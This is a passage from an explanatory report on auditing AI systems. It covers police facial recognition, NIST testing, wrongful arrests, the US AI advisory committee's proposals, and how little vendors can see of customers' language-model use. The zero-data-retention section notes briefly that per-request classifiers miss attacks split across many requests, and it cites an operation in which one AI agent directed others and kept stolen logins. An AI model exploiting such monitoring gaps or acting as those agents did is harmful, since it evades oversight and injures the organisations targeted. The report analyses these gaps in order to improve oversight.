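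Gomez complained in *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (2020) that Amazon's 102-word announcement did not even make clear whether the company would stop selling Rekognition to police departments. In May 2021, Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software until further notice (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

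The moratorium is narrow. Amazon told Computer Weekly in 2024 that it covered police departments' use of the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", and denied having relaxed it. The question arose because the Justice Department had disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that neither Amazon nor the department would at first say whether the project involved facial recognition. Amazon later said that nothing in the disclosure suggested a violation of the moratorium.

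A former employee, Charles Forrest, has also claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke the moratorium by selling Rekognition to British police. Amazon denies it (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). Outsiders have little way to check who is right, because Amazon wrote the moratorium and decides whether a customer complies with it.

Rekognition remains on sale in 2026, although Amazon closed its streaming video and bulk image analysis features to new customers in April (AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*). Police can also buy facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI told The New York Times that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its app, according to Boghani.

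### What NIST measures

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main independent tests of facial recognition. Vendors submit their software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on large collections of photos of people whose identities it already knows.

NIST tests two tasks. In verification, the software checks whether two photos show the same person, as when somebody unlocks a phone. In identification, it searches a database for one face, which is what police usually want. NIST counts false negatives, when the software misses the right person, and false positives, when it matches two different people.

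In NIST's continuing tests of identification, the best products now miss well under 1% of people when searching about 12 million police mugshots, but results vary considerably between products. In 2019 NIST tested verification with 189 algorithms and found that false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. These findings contradicted Raji and Buolamwini's critics, who had argued that uneven accuracy was a problem only for software that guesses a person's sex.

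Amazon did not take part in NIST's 2019 study. AWS had said earlier that Rekognition was a large cloud system that nobody could download and test elsewhere, and that the company would welcome working with NIST on a test of the live service. The explanation is plausible, but Amazon's absence left police without NIST results for the product that Washington County was using.

### From a good test result to a wrongful arrest

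A vendor can truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1% in NIST's tests, but police using the same software can still arrest innocent people. One reason is image quality. Mugshots show a person facing the camera in good light, but a security camera may catch half a face from above. Anima Anandkumar, formerly a principal scientist at Amazon, told Frontline that facial recognition was not "battle-tested" on the dark or grainy images that police may have. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on ordinary photos than on the official portraits they tested.

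Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. In the ACLU's test, Rekognition compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photos, or about 13.4 million pairs of faces, and returned 28 false matches. That is roughly one per 480,000 pairs, but one in 19 members got a false match because each was compared with 25,000 photos. At the same rate, a search of ten million photos would produce about 21 false matches per person. Police can reduce these by raising the threshold for a match, as Amazon did in its own test, but with a poor picture the search may then miss the true match too.

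NIST's figure for missed people also covers only searches where the right person is in the database. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches without a threshold, and the culprit is in the database for 600 of them. If the software ranks the culprit first in 99% of those 600, it misses only six. But the top candidate is innocent in those six searches and in the 400 where the culprit isn't in the database, so an officer who always arrested the top candidate would be wrong about 40% of the time.

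The harm therefore depends heavily on what officers do with the list. Police in the United States need "probable cause" to make an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in Florida in which police treated a candidate from a search as probable cause instead of a lead to investigate. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges in a lawsuit that police in North Dakota did the same (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

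CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, since some people never learn that a search led police to them. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police have run and how many arrests followed.

### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

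In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. He went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following year. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes his lawsuit against the detective, who has yet to present a defence at trial.

The software made the first mistake by matching the wrong man. Some searches will always do this, so the police department's policy, according to the complaint, treated a match only as a lead that could not establish identity by itself. The policy apparently did not prevent an arrest that violated it.

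The next safeguard was the detective's investigation, but the complaint alleges that he did not adequately investigate or verify who Osorio was. One obvious question was whether Osorio had been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been there, but by then he had already been in jail.

In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution does not allow police to arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective could not, at this stage, rely on qualified immunity, a doctrine that often protects officials from being sued. The ruling gives police a stronger reason to follow policies like the one in Florence, though it does not establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges.

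A better test of the software would probably not have prevented the arrest. Even a product with an excellent NIST score sometimes returns the wrong person, and the police were responsible for catching the error. Testing can still reduce the number of innocent people who appear on a list of possible matches, and Gender Shades suggests that vendors respond when outsiders publish bad results.

### Evidence that only the police have

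Anyone with access to a facial recognition product can test it, with or without the vendor's consent. But to find out whether police use it safely, an auditor would need the pictures officers searched with, the match threshold, the list of candidates returned, and a record of what officers did before making an arrest. Even Amazon, which ran the searches on its own servers, would not have had that record.

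A police force with good records could work out how many searches led to an arrest, how many of those cases collapsed, and whether the mistakes affected one group more than others. It would still miss some errors, because an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner would appear in the records as a correct match.

Defendants can sometimes obtain the evidence for their own case, as the man in Florida did, but one case is little help in estimating how often a police force makes errors. To measure that, police would have to run planned trials and publish figures on all their searches, as the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee has proposed.

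## The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US president on AI but does not conduct audits. In November 2023 it recommended a system for collecting reports of harm from AI. In 2024 it proposed that federal law enforcement agencies disclose which AI tools they use and how often, test them in real conditions, and publish the results. Together these proposals would have produced much of the evidence that outsiders lack about police use of AI.

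### What the committee is and what it can do

Congress created the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021 when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. The committee first met in May 2022. NIST, the agency that tests facial recognition software, provides its management support. The agency's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* lists the subjects on which the committee must advise, from American competitiveness and the AI workforce to accountability and legal rights.

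The same Act requires a subcommittee on law enforcement, which began work in August 2023. The subcommittee's roadmap (NAIAC, 2024) sorts police AI by purpose instead of by technology, because the ethics of a tool depend partly on what police use it for.

The committee can only give advice, and its recommendations "have no direct authority", according to FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory*. It cannot inspect a product, subpoena records or order an agency to stop using a tool. When the subcommittee suspected that the Justice Department had left AI tools off its public list, it had to compare the list with reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

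### Who sat on it

The committee had 27 members in September 2024, according to the list in NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024):

| | Members |
|---|---|
| **AI vendors, suppliers and their trade group** | James Manyika (Google, vice chair), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Ashley Llorens (Microsoft), Swami Sivasubramanian (Amazon Web Services), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Paula Goldman (Salesforce), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot), Reggie Townsend (SAS Institute), Keith Strier (AMD), Victoria Espinel (BSA) |
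| **AI auditing and governance firms** | Navrina Singh (Credo AI), Liz O'Sullivan (Vera) |
| **Universities** | David Danks (UC San Diego), Daniel Ho (Stanford), Ayanna Howard (Ohio State), Christopher Howard (ASU Enterprise), Jon Kleinberg (Cornell), Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon), Fred Oswald (Rice) |
| **Nonprofits and unions** | Miriam Vogel (EqualAI, chair), Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO), Angie Cooper (Heartland Forward), Susan Gonzales (AIandYou), Janet Haven (Data & Society) |
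| **Others** | Aneesh Chopra (Arcadia), Beth Cobert (CBRE Group), Trooper Sanders (Wise Whisper) |

Such panels commonly include both academics and people from companies. The president's science council in the first Trump administration had eight university scientists and seven people from private industry, according to AIP.

The police subcommittee's ten members included an assistant police chief from Miami, a lawyer from the ACLU, the head of AI at Palantir, and the chief revenue officer of Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition.

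When the subcommittee discussed making agencies publish yearly figures on their use of AI, Palantir's Anthony Bak said that internal systems should be able to produce them "very easily". Benji Hutchinson of Rank One agreed that it would not be an "overly complex task", though he expected trouble getting agencies to use a common standard (FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?*). Because companies that build and sell these systems know what records the systems keep, these statements would have made it hard for other vendors to argue that the idea was impractical.

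The committee also had conflicts of interest. One of the subcommittee's recommendations would let AI companies propose field tests of their own tools, with government support that could include buying the equipment. Palantir and Rank One could have gained from that. Credo AI and Vera could expect more business from almost any new requirement to check AI systems. Most of the committee's proposals on deployed systems also put duties on government agencies rather than vendors, which suited the vendors on the committee.

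There is some evidence on the other side. The full committee, whose members included an Amazon vice president, approved proposals that criticised the Justice Department for leaving facial recognition off its public list, just after the FBI disclosed a project with Amazon's Rekognition. The document records only that a quorum approved the proposals, so how Amazon's representative voted is unclear. Unlike a vendor's auditor, members were not approving a particular product for a fee. The committee also met in public and published the names of members' employers, so readers can take members' interests into account, which most readers of an audit report cannot do.

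### Gaps in the public lists of government AI

A 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of how they use AI. The Justice Department's 2022 inventory was one page long and listed a single use by the FBI, a system for sorting crime tips. By then the FBI had used facial recognition in criminal investigations for almost a decade, and a GAO audit had found that three other agencies in the department used it significantly. The 2023 inventory had a few more entries but still omitted facial recognition.

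NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024) attributes the absence of some programmes from the Justice Department's AI inventory to an exception for "sensitive" police uses. GAO had found that the department complied with all the inventory requirements. When asked about the missing programmes, GAO explained that the department itself had judged them sensitive. Nobody outside the department checked that judgement. The FBI had already described its facial recognition system in a public privacy document, so its existence was not secret.

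In February 2024 the committee proposed a strong presumption that agencies would disclose their use of AI tools. They could withhold details whose release would substantially undermine a live investigation or endanger someone, but they would still have to disclose that they use a type of tool. The agency's chief AI officer would have to approve each omission, and the agency would have to record its reasons.

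A second exception covered AI in "common commercial products", such as word processors. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) points out that facial recognition and licence plate readers are also sold commercially, and that police could build a predictive model in Microsoft Excel. The committee wanted a tool's inclusion in the inventory to depend on what the agency uses it for. An agency would have to report using Excel to predict who will commit a crime, but not using it for a holiday rota.

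In the same month, NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommended that police write a policy for each tool that could affect people's rights or safety, and publish that policy if the tool belongs on the inventory.

### Counting uses, and looking beyond the model

A list of tools does not show how much police use them. On a visit to Miami, subcommittee members asked how many times a year police used facial recognition and were told "around 40". Jane Bambauer, the subcommittee's chair, told FedScoop that this changed the impression considerably. A tool that seems low-risk may also deserve more attention if police use it thousands of times.

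NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (May 2024) recommends yearly public figures on how often an agency used each high-risk tool, for what purpose, in which staff roles and at what cost. For facial recognition, the agency would break down its searches by type of crime and source of the picture. If its policy allowed searches only for violent crimes, but the yearly summary showed that 120 of 300 searches were for theft, the public could see that the agency was breaking its own policy.

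The proposed minimum does not include errors. A reader would learn that an agency had run 300 searches, but not how many led to an arrest or how many of those arrests were mistakes. The suggestions for gunshot detection are better in this respect because they include the number of alerts and the cases that followed from them.

NAIAC's other May 2024 document on this subject, *AI Safety*, concerns AI generally. It argues that nobody can judge an AI system's safety from the model alone, because safety depends heavily on where and how people use the system. It cites research that found 86% of generative AI evaluations looked at what the system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. The committee asked the government to fund the neglected kinds of testing, and asked the new US AI Safety Institute to cover simple automated decision systems as well as the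 most advanced models.

### The field-test checklist

The committee's most practical contribution is the checklist it approved unanimously in September 2024 for police departments that want to try an AI tool before adopting it fully. A vendor's own tests often have not been independently verified and may not reflect the conditions in which a particular department works.

Gunshot detection is a good example. Microphones around a city pick up loud bangs, software flags the likely gunshots, and the police get an alert with a location. Suppose a city with 12 police precincts is considering such a system.

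On the checklist, the department first describes what the tool is and how it works, then ticks the intended uses from a list of categories. Here the use is "event detection". If detectives also wanted to use the recordings against a particular suspect, the department would have to tick "investigation of an identified subject" as well.

The department then states which crimes the tool may not be used for, which staff may not use it, what training users need, and whether its output can justify a search or a warrant. The last point matters most here, because an alert doesn't identify who fired. The city might decide that an alert is enough to send a patrol car but not to search a man walking nearby. The department also links to its assessment of the tool's likely impact.

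The test also needs a baseline, which is what the police would do without the tool. They currently hear about shootings from emergency calls, so the test should compare calls plus alerts with calls alone, because many alerts will only repeat what a caller has already reported.

The department then picks the most rigorous test it can manage. The checklist offers six methods, and they might work as follows for this city, from weakest to strongest:

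| Method | How the city could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched case study** | Compare a few shootings that triggered alerts with similar ones that did not | Very few cases |
| **Before and after** | Compare the year before installation with the year after | Crime may change for other reasons |
| **Difference-in-differences** | Compare the city's change with the change in a similar city that has no system | The cities may not be similar enough |
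| **Staggered rollout** | Install the system in a few precincts at a time | Effects may spill over into other precincts |
| **Randomised trial** | Send patrols to a random half of the alerts | Ignoring the other half may be unethical |
| **Blind randomised trial** | The same, without telling officers whether a report came from the system or another source | Officers may guess |

The choice of test can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the share of shootings that police solve rises from 30% to 38% after installation. A before-and-after test would give an estimated effect of eight percentage points. But if the share also rose from 30% to 35% in a similar city without the system, the difference-in-differences estimate would be three points.

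A staggered rollout is probably the best this city could do, because ignoring an alert could leave someone bleeding at the scene. But if alerts draw patrol cars away from precincts without microphones, police there will respond more slowly, and the system will look better than it is.

The longest part of the checklist covers what to measure, starting with accuracy. The department needs a way to establish what happened without relying on the tool. If officers respond to 1,000 alerts and find shell casings, a victim or a witness at 150 of them, the other 850 may have been fireworks or real shots that left no evidence. The department can estimate missed shootings by checking hospital records and emergency calls. If it knows of 50 shootings within range of the microphones and the tool detected 40, the tool missed 20%. The checklist also covers wider results, such as how many cases the police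 solve and how many people they search or arrest by mistake.

The department should then compare those results across groups of people and areas. Suppose four-fifths of alerts are unfounded in each of two neighbourhoods, but one gets 800 alerts and the other 100. The error rate is the same, yet police make 640 pointless visits to the first neighbourhood and 80 to the second. The checklist would reveal this disparity because it covers differences in how often police use the tool as well as in how often the tool is wrong.

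Other measures cover harms to the public, such as lost privacy, time spent being questioned, fear and the use of force. The department should also record officers' hours and response times, and ask residents whether they trust the police.

The last item is how long the test will run and when the department will repeat it. A small city may need several years, because if it has 60 shootings a year and solves 18 without the system and 24 with it, the improvement could easily be due to chance. A major software upgrade would be a good reason to test again.

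Miami offers some evidence that police can test AI tools in the field. FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say* reports that the city's police studied the AI tools in their crime centre and found that the testing "wasn't onerous". Cases that used the centre had 66% better odds of being solved than similar cases that did not. If 40% of the similar cases were solved, for example, that would mean about 53% of the cases that used the centre were solved. The study was not a randomised trial, so detectives may have used the centre more in cases that were easier to solve.

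The subcommittee wanted federal agencies to publish their test plans and results even if they rejected the tool, so that a vendor could not advertise its successful tests while the failed ones stayed hidden. An agency could skip its own test if another agency had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in similar conditions. The weak point is that the department being tested chooses the method and the measures, much as a vendor does in an invited audit. Outsiders could criticise those choices once they were published, but they would not get the underlying case files.

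### Harms that only appear later

A field test can also miss rare harms. If a tool leads to one wrongful arrest in every 2,000 uses, a trial of 500 uses has about a 78% chance of including none. In November 2023, the committee had recommended a way to catch such cases in "Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting" (NIST's *NAIAC* (2025)).

An adverse event report describes a harm or near miss and goes to a body that collects such reports from many places. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that healthcare and transport have long used these reporting systems. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the paper, sat on the committee.

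Suppose a hospital uses AI software to write notes from doctors' conversations with patients. A patient says she is allergic to penicillin, but the software records that she has no allergies. A nurse spots the mistake and corrects it. The hospital assumes the error was isolated and doesn't report it to the vendor.

Now suppose that nine hospitals each have one such near miss and report it to the same body, with the product's name and version and the date. The body notices that all nine happened after the same update, so it can ask the vendor to find the fault and warn other hospitals before a patient gets the wrong drug. Neither the vendor nor any single hospital could have seen the pattern without the combined reports.

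*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. Victims' reports matter because organizations may not know about every harm. For example, if a nurse misses a mistake, the patient might have a reaction at home that the hospital never learns about. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports to get a more accurate picture. Existing databases rely mainly on news stories, which the Federation of American Scientists believes cover only a small fraction of incidents.

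Reports alone cannot show how common a problem is, because some products are used far more than others. A product with ten reports from 100,000 uses has ten times as many reports per use as one with 40 reports from four million uses. Yearly usage figures, like those the committee proposed for police tools, would help. Reports also depend on somebody connecting the harm with AI, which a person refused a loan or a job interview often can't do.

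Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* gives the main objections. The policy analyst Adam Thierer doubted the value of broad reporting, preferred a focus on critical incidents, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replied that a company that learned from the reports would have evidence in court that it had acted reasonably. That is true of a company that fixes the problem, but a company that files reports and does nothing will have documented its own negligence. People who report promptly would probably need some legal protection. Thierer's narrower system would cost less, but it would leave out near misses like the nurse's, which reveal problems before anyone is harmed.

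### What happened to the proposals

The committee claims a good deal of influence on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its own summary (NAIAC, 2024) lists eight of its ideas that the order put into practice, such as appointing a chief AI officer in each agency. None of the proposals described above is on the list. They all came after the order, so their best chance of being adopted was in the detailed rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes for agencies.

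OMB issued those rules on 28 March 2024 in a memo from its director, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The rules required agencies to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions, have it independently evaluated, and keep monitoring it. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI*, agencies also had to look for significant disparities between groups in actual use, and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not reduce the risk of discrimination.

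These requirements closely resemble the committee's field tests but came before them. The checklist appeared six months later, cited OMB's rule, and was meant to explain how to follow it. OMB does not appear to have adopted the checklist, the rule on publishing test results, or the yearly usage figures.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo. The federal chief information officer complained that "unnecessary bureaucracy" had held back agencies' use of AI (White House, 2025). The new rules still require a chief AI officer and special precautions for "high-impact" AI (AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025)). This includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, credit, jobs or health. Agencies must test these systems before use and assess their impact, according to ML Strategies.

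More of the 2024 framework survived the change of president than might be expected. But the Federation of American Scientists describes the new version as more flexible and more dependent on each agency, and the National Law Review notes that agencies can waive both the precautions and the transparency requirements if they can justify it. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny can therefore provide much of the justification itself, which was also the committee's complaint about the inventories.

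The inventories have improved the most. The FBI disclosed its Rekognition project shortly before the subcommittee voted on its proposals, so the proposals did not cause that disclosure, though the subcommittee was already asking questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) now requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually, which is close to the committee's principle that a tool's purpose should determine whether it is listed.

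The Justice Department's 2025 inventory has 315 entries, compared with the single FBI use in 2022. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that the FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50 in a year. Some of that increase must come from greater use of AI rather than greater openness. The department also merged tools used by several of its agencies into single entries, which can hide differences in how each agency uses them. It still withholds some information because of legal and policy restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

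Adverse event reporting made the least progress. OMB's rules govern only federal agencies, so they could not have created a reporting system for hospitals, companies and the public. Such a system would probably require a new law, and Congress has not passed one.

### The committee since January 2025

On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the committee approved a draft report for his administration (Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025)). The draft (NAIAC, 2025) covers ten priorities, including jobs, education and small business. Its main proposals do not include adverse event reporting, inventories or field tests. The section on law enforcement is about protecting Americans from criminals who use AI, and does not mention checking the AI that police use.

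The draft's closest proposal to the earlier work is a common way of testing AI models for government, modelled on an existing scheme for approving cloud computing services. The draft also suggests an international network of teams that would report and respond to AI incidents. The committee presumably chose subjects that the new administration might welcome. It hoped for a "dialog" with the president's AI staff, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025).

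There is little sign that the dialogue took place. According to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), the terms of 23 of the 27 members were due to end in April 2025, and those of the other four, who joined in 2024, in September 2027. The police subcommittee's terms were due to end in March 2026. The subcommittee drafted a framework for police use of facial recognition in July 2024, but NIST's list of the committee's published work does not include it.

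According to NIST's page, updated on 22 July 2026, no meetings were scheduled. The page did not name the current members, but readers could email for a list. The committee still existed in law, and NIST was still accepting nominations. NIST also said that members might be asked for advice on the president's AI Action Plan. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to help Congress renew the Act that created the committee (House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026)).

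### Compared with an auditing firm

The committee could examine a whole system of government, whereas an auditing firm usually examines only what a client hires it to check. No audit of a facial recognition vendor would have shown that the Justice Department had left the technology off its public list. The committee could also propose the same duties for every federal agency, including those that would never invite an auditor. It designed its field test for the police rather than for vendors because it saw that the police hold the best evidence about the tools they use.

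But the committee never tested a police tool or reviewed a case file, so it could not say whether any particular system had harmed anyone. METR's staff learned far more about Anthropic, even with the redactions, than the committee could learn about the FBI. The committee's proposed requirements were mostly for federal agencies. It proposed only money and guidance for local forces, such as the Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition and the Kentucky police who arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio.

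Unlike an auditing firm with several clients, the committee advised only the president, and a new president could stop asking for its advice. The checklist does not depend on the president in the same way, because a city council could require its police to complete one and publish the results before the council pays for a new tool.

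## Business customers and downloaded models that the vendor cannot monitor

Amazon knew little about how police used Rekognition, although every search ran on its own servers. Language model vendors often know even less about their customers. Some businesses have contracts that stop the vendor from storing their data, and others use the model through a different company's cloud. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the vendor.

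Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarise claims. One summary leaves out a doctor's letter, and a clerk who reads only the summary refuses the claim. Whether the vendor could find the faulty summary depends on how the insurer got the model.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the vendor does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after returning the response. Anthropic offers this arrangement to approved businesses under the terms in its *API and data retention*.

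The arrangement has several exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically check for breaches of its usage policy, and may keep the text of a flagged conversation for up to two years. Files that a customer uploads through a separate service stay on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes them or they expire. Consumer subscriptions don't qualify for the arrangement.

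None of these exceptions would help with the insurer's faulty summary. Leaving out a letter doesn't break any usage policy, so the classifiers probably wouldn't flag it.

Zero data retention also makes deliberate misuse harder to detect. A classifier that checks each request separately can miss an attack split into many innocent-looking requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives the example of an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

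In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its strongest models. Under its *Covered Models* policy, it keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The policy covered six models by late November. It also applied to customers who had zero data retention through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse across many requests without keeping customers' data. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* says OpenAI began rolling out this system, Private Safety Processing, on 22 September.

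Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In the meantime, Anthropic let some customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention.

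The two systems work in much the same way. The customer keeps its conversations in cloud storage that it controls, encrypted with its own keys. The vendor's software examines traffic from a period together for suspicious patterns and alerts the customer if it finds one. The customer's security team then investigates. Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

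The two systems differ mainly in what the vendor learns. In the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes alerts that go directly to the customer, whose own people "take it from there".

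OpenAI's version seems better for oversight, because someone outside the customer learns that something happened. If a company's managers were themselves misusing the model, an alert to their own security team might achieve little. Anthropic presumably still runs its usual checks on each request, but those checks miss an attack spread over many requests.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It would then keep their conversations in encrypted logs on its own systems, with no human review unless the law requires it. A customer can therefore lose zero data retention without changing its behaviour.

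Both systems look mainly for misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions. Anthropic lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and signs of stolen passwords. A claim summary with a missing letter is not on the list, so the vendor still would not find it.

### Models inside another company's cloud

The insurer might instead use Claude through the cloud company that already hosts its other software, such as Amazon or Google. The product names can mislead an auditor. Anthropic processes the customer's data on "Claude Platform on AWS", but Amazon processes it on Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude on Amazon's cloud. Google sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, so an auditor who knows only that the insurer uses "Claude on Google Cloud" does not know which company to ask for records.

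On Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider's terms govern the data. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to its strongest models there, but the stored conversations stay in the cloud provider's systems. Amazon or Google also runs the new safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that the entire data flow remains within that provider's environment.

Anthropic presumably learns how much customers use its models on these services, because it earns money from that use. It could see from billing totals that usage had doubled, but not whether the extra requests were for claim summaries or marketing emails, or whether the answers were any good.

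The evidence about one refused claim is then split among three companies. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, the cloud provider may have the conversation, and the insurer knows that the clerk refused the claim. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that such evidence stays separate because commercial customers expect confidentiality from their suppliers. A cloud provider might analyse anonymised traffic for safety or business reasons, but it has no obvious reason to give the results to the insurer's auditor.

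### Open-weight models

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. If an insurer runs such a model on its own computers, the vendor sees none of the prompts, responses or alerts.

Someone other than the vendor can sometimes monitor an open-weight model. Stein and colleagues point out that many businesses use these models through a cloud provider or run them on rented servers. In those cases, a host still processes the traffic. Monitoring becomes much harder when thousands of companies and individuals run the model on their own hardware.

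A vendor may know how many times people have downloaded its model, but it can learn little from that number about how much the model is used. One download could serve a hobbyist who tries the model once or an insurer with 2,000 clerks, and people can share copies.

The vendor also can't withdraw a faulty model. If the vendor discovered that the model often ignored attachments to long documents, it could publish a corrected version, but the insurer might never hear about it. People can train the model further, so its behaviour may no longer match what the vendor tested.

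With open weights, auditors can download the model and examine its internals without asking the vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI allow only a few evaluators to examine the internals of their models. But such an audit would cover only the model as the vendor released it, not the instructions the insurer gives it, the documents the insurer feeds in, or what the insurer's clerks do with the summaries.

| How the customer gets the model | What the vendor sees | Who has the conversations |
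|---|---|---|
| **Directly, with 30-day retention** | The conversations | The vendor, and the customer if it keeps them |
| **Directly, with ordinary zero data retention** | Results of safety checks, and the text of flagged conversations | The customer, if it keeps them |
| **Anthropic's new safeguards** | Its software reads the text, but its staff cannot | The customer |
| **OpenAI's new safeguards** | Category and severity of alerts | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
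| **Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Claude** | Probably little beyond the volume of use | The cloud provider or the customer |
| **Open weights on the customer's own machines** | Nothing | The customer, if it keeps them |

### How much the unseen share matters

A vendor that sees only part of the use of its model can say very little about the rate of harm overall. Let p be the share of use it sees, r the rate of harm in that share, and u the unknown rate in the rest. The overall rate is:

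pr + (1 − p)u

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies somewhere between pr and pr + (1 − p).

Suppose customers use a model a million times. The vendor sees 600,000 of those uses (p = 0.6) and finds that 60 were harmful (r = 1 in 10,000). Anywhere from none to all of the other 400,000 could be harmful. The total number of harmful uses is therefore between 60 and 400,060, or between 0.006% and about 40% of all uses.

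Nobody would seriously expect a rate of 40%. But the vendor's data cannot rule it out, so any lower limit depends on an assumption about the uses it did not see:

| Assumed rate of harm in the unseen 40% | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| **Same as in the seen part** | 1 in 10,000 |
| **10 times as high** | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| **100 times as high** | 40.6 in 10,000 |
| **No assumption** | Up to about 4,000 in 10,000 |

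The rate of harm probably differs between use that the vendor can monitor and use that it cannot. Customers with zero data retention often work in finance, healthcare or law, where a mistake can do more damage than in a casual chat. They may also have more staff to catch mistakes, so their rate could be higher or lower. People who intend to cause harm have a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors.

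Monitoring a larger share of use helps, but without assumptions about the rest, the vendor would need to see nearly all use to set a useful upper limit on the overall rate. To show that the rate was at most 0.1%, it would have to see just over 99.9% of use. With open-weight models, the monitored share is unknown because nobody counts what people do on their own machines.

The calculation also assumes that r is accurate. If the vendor's checks catch only one harmful use in five, the 60 it found imply a total of about 300. Some harms can't be detected from the conversation alone. The insurer's faulty summary, for example, might look good to anyone who had not read the claim file.

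A vendor can still make an honest claim from such data by reporting, for example, that it found harm in 1 in 10,000 of the conversations it checked, along with what share of use those conversations represent and how it checked them. An auditor should object if the vendor drops these details and claims that its model causes harm once in 10,000 uses.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

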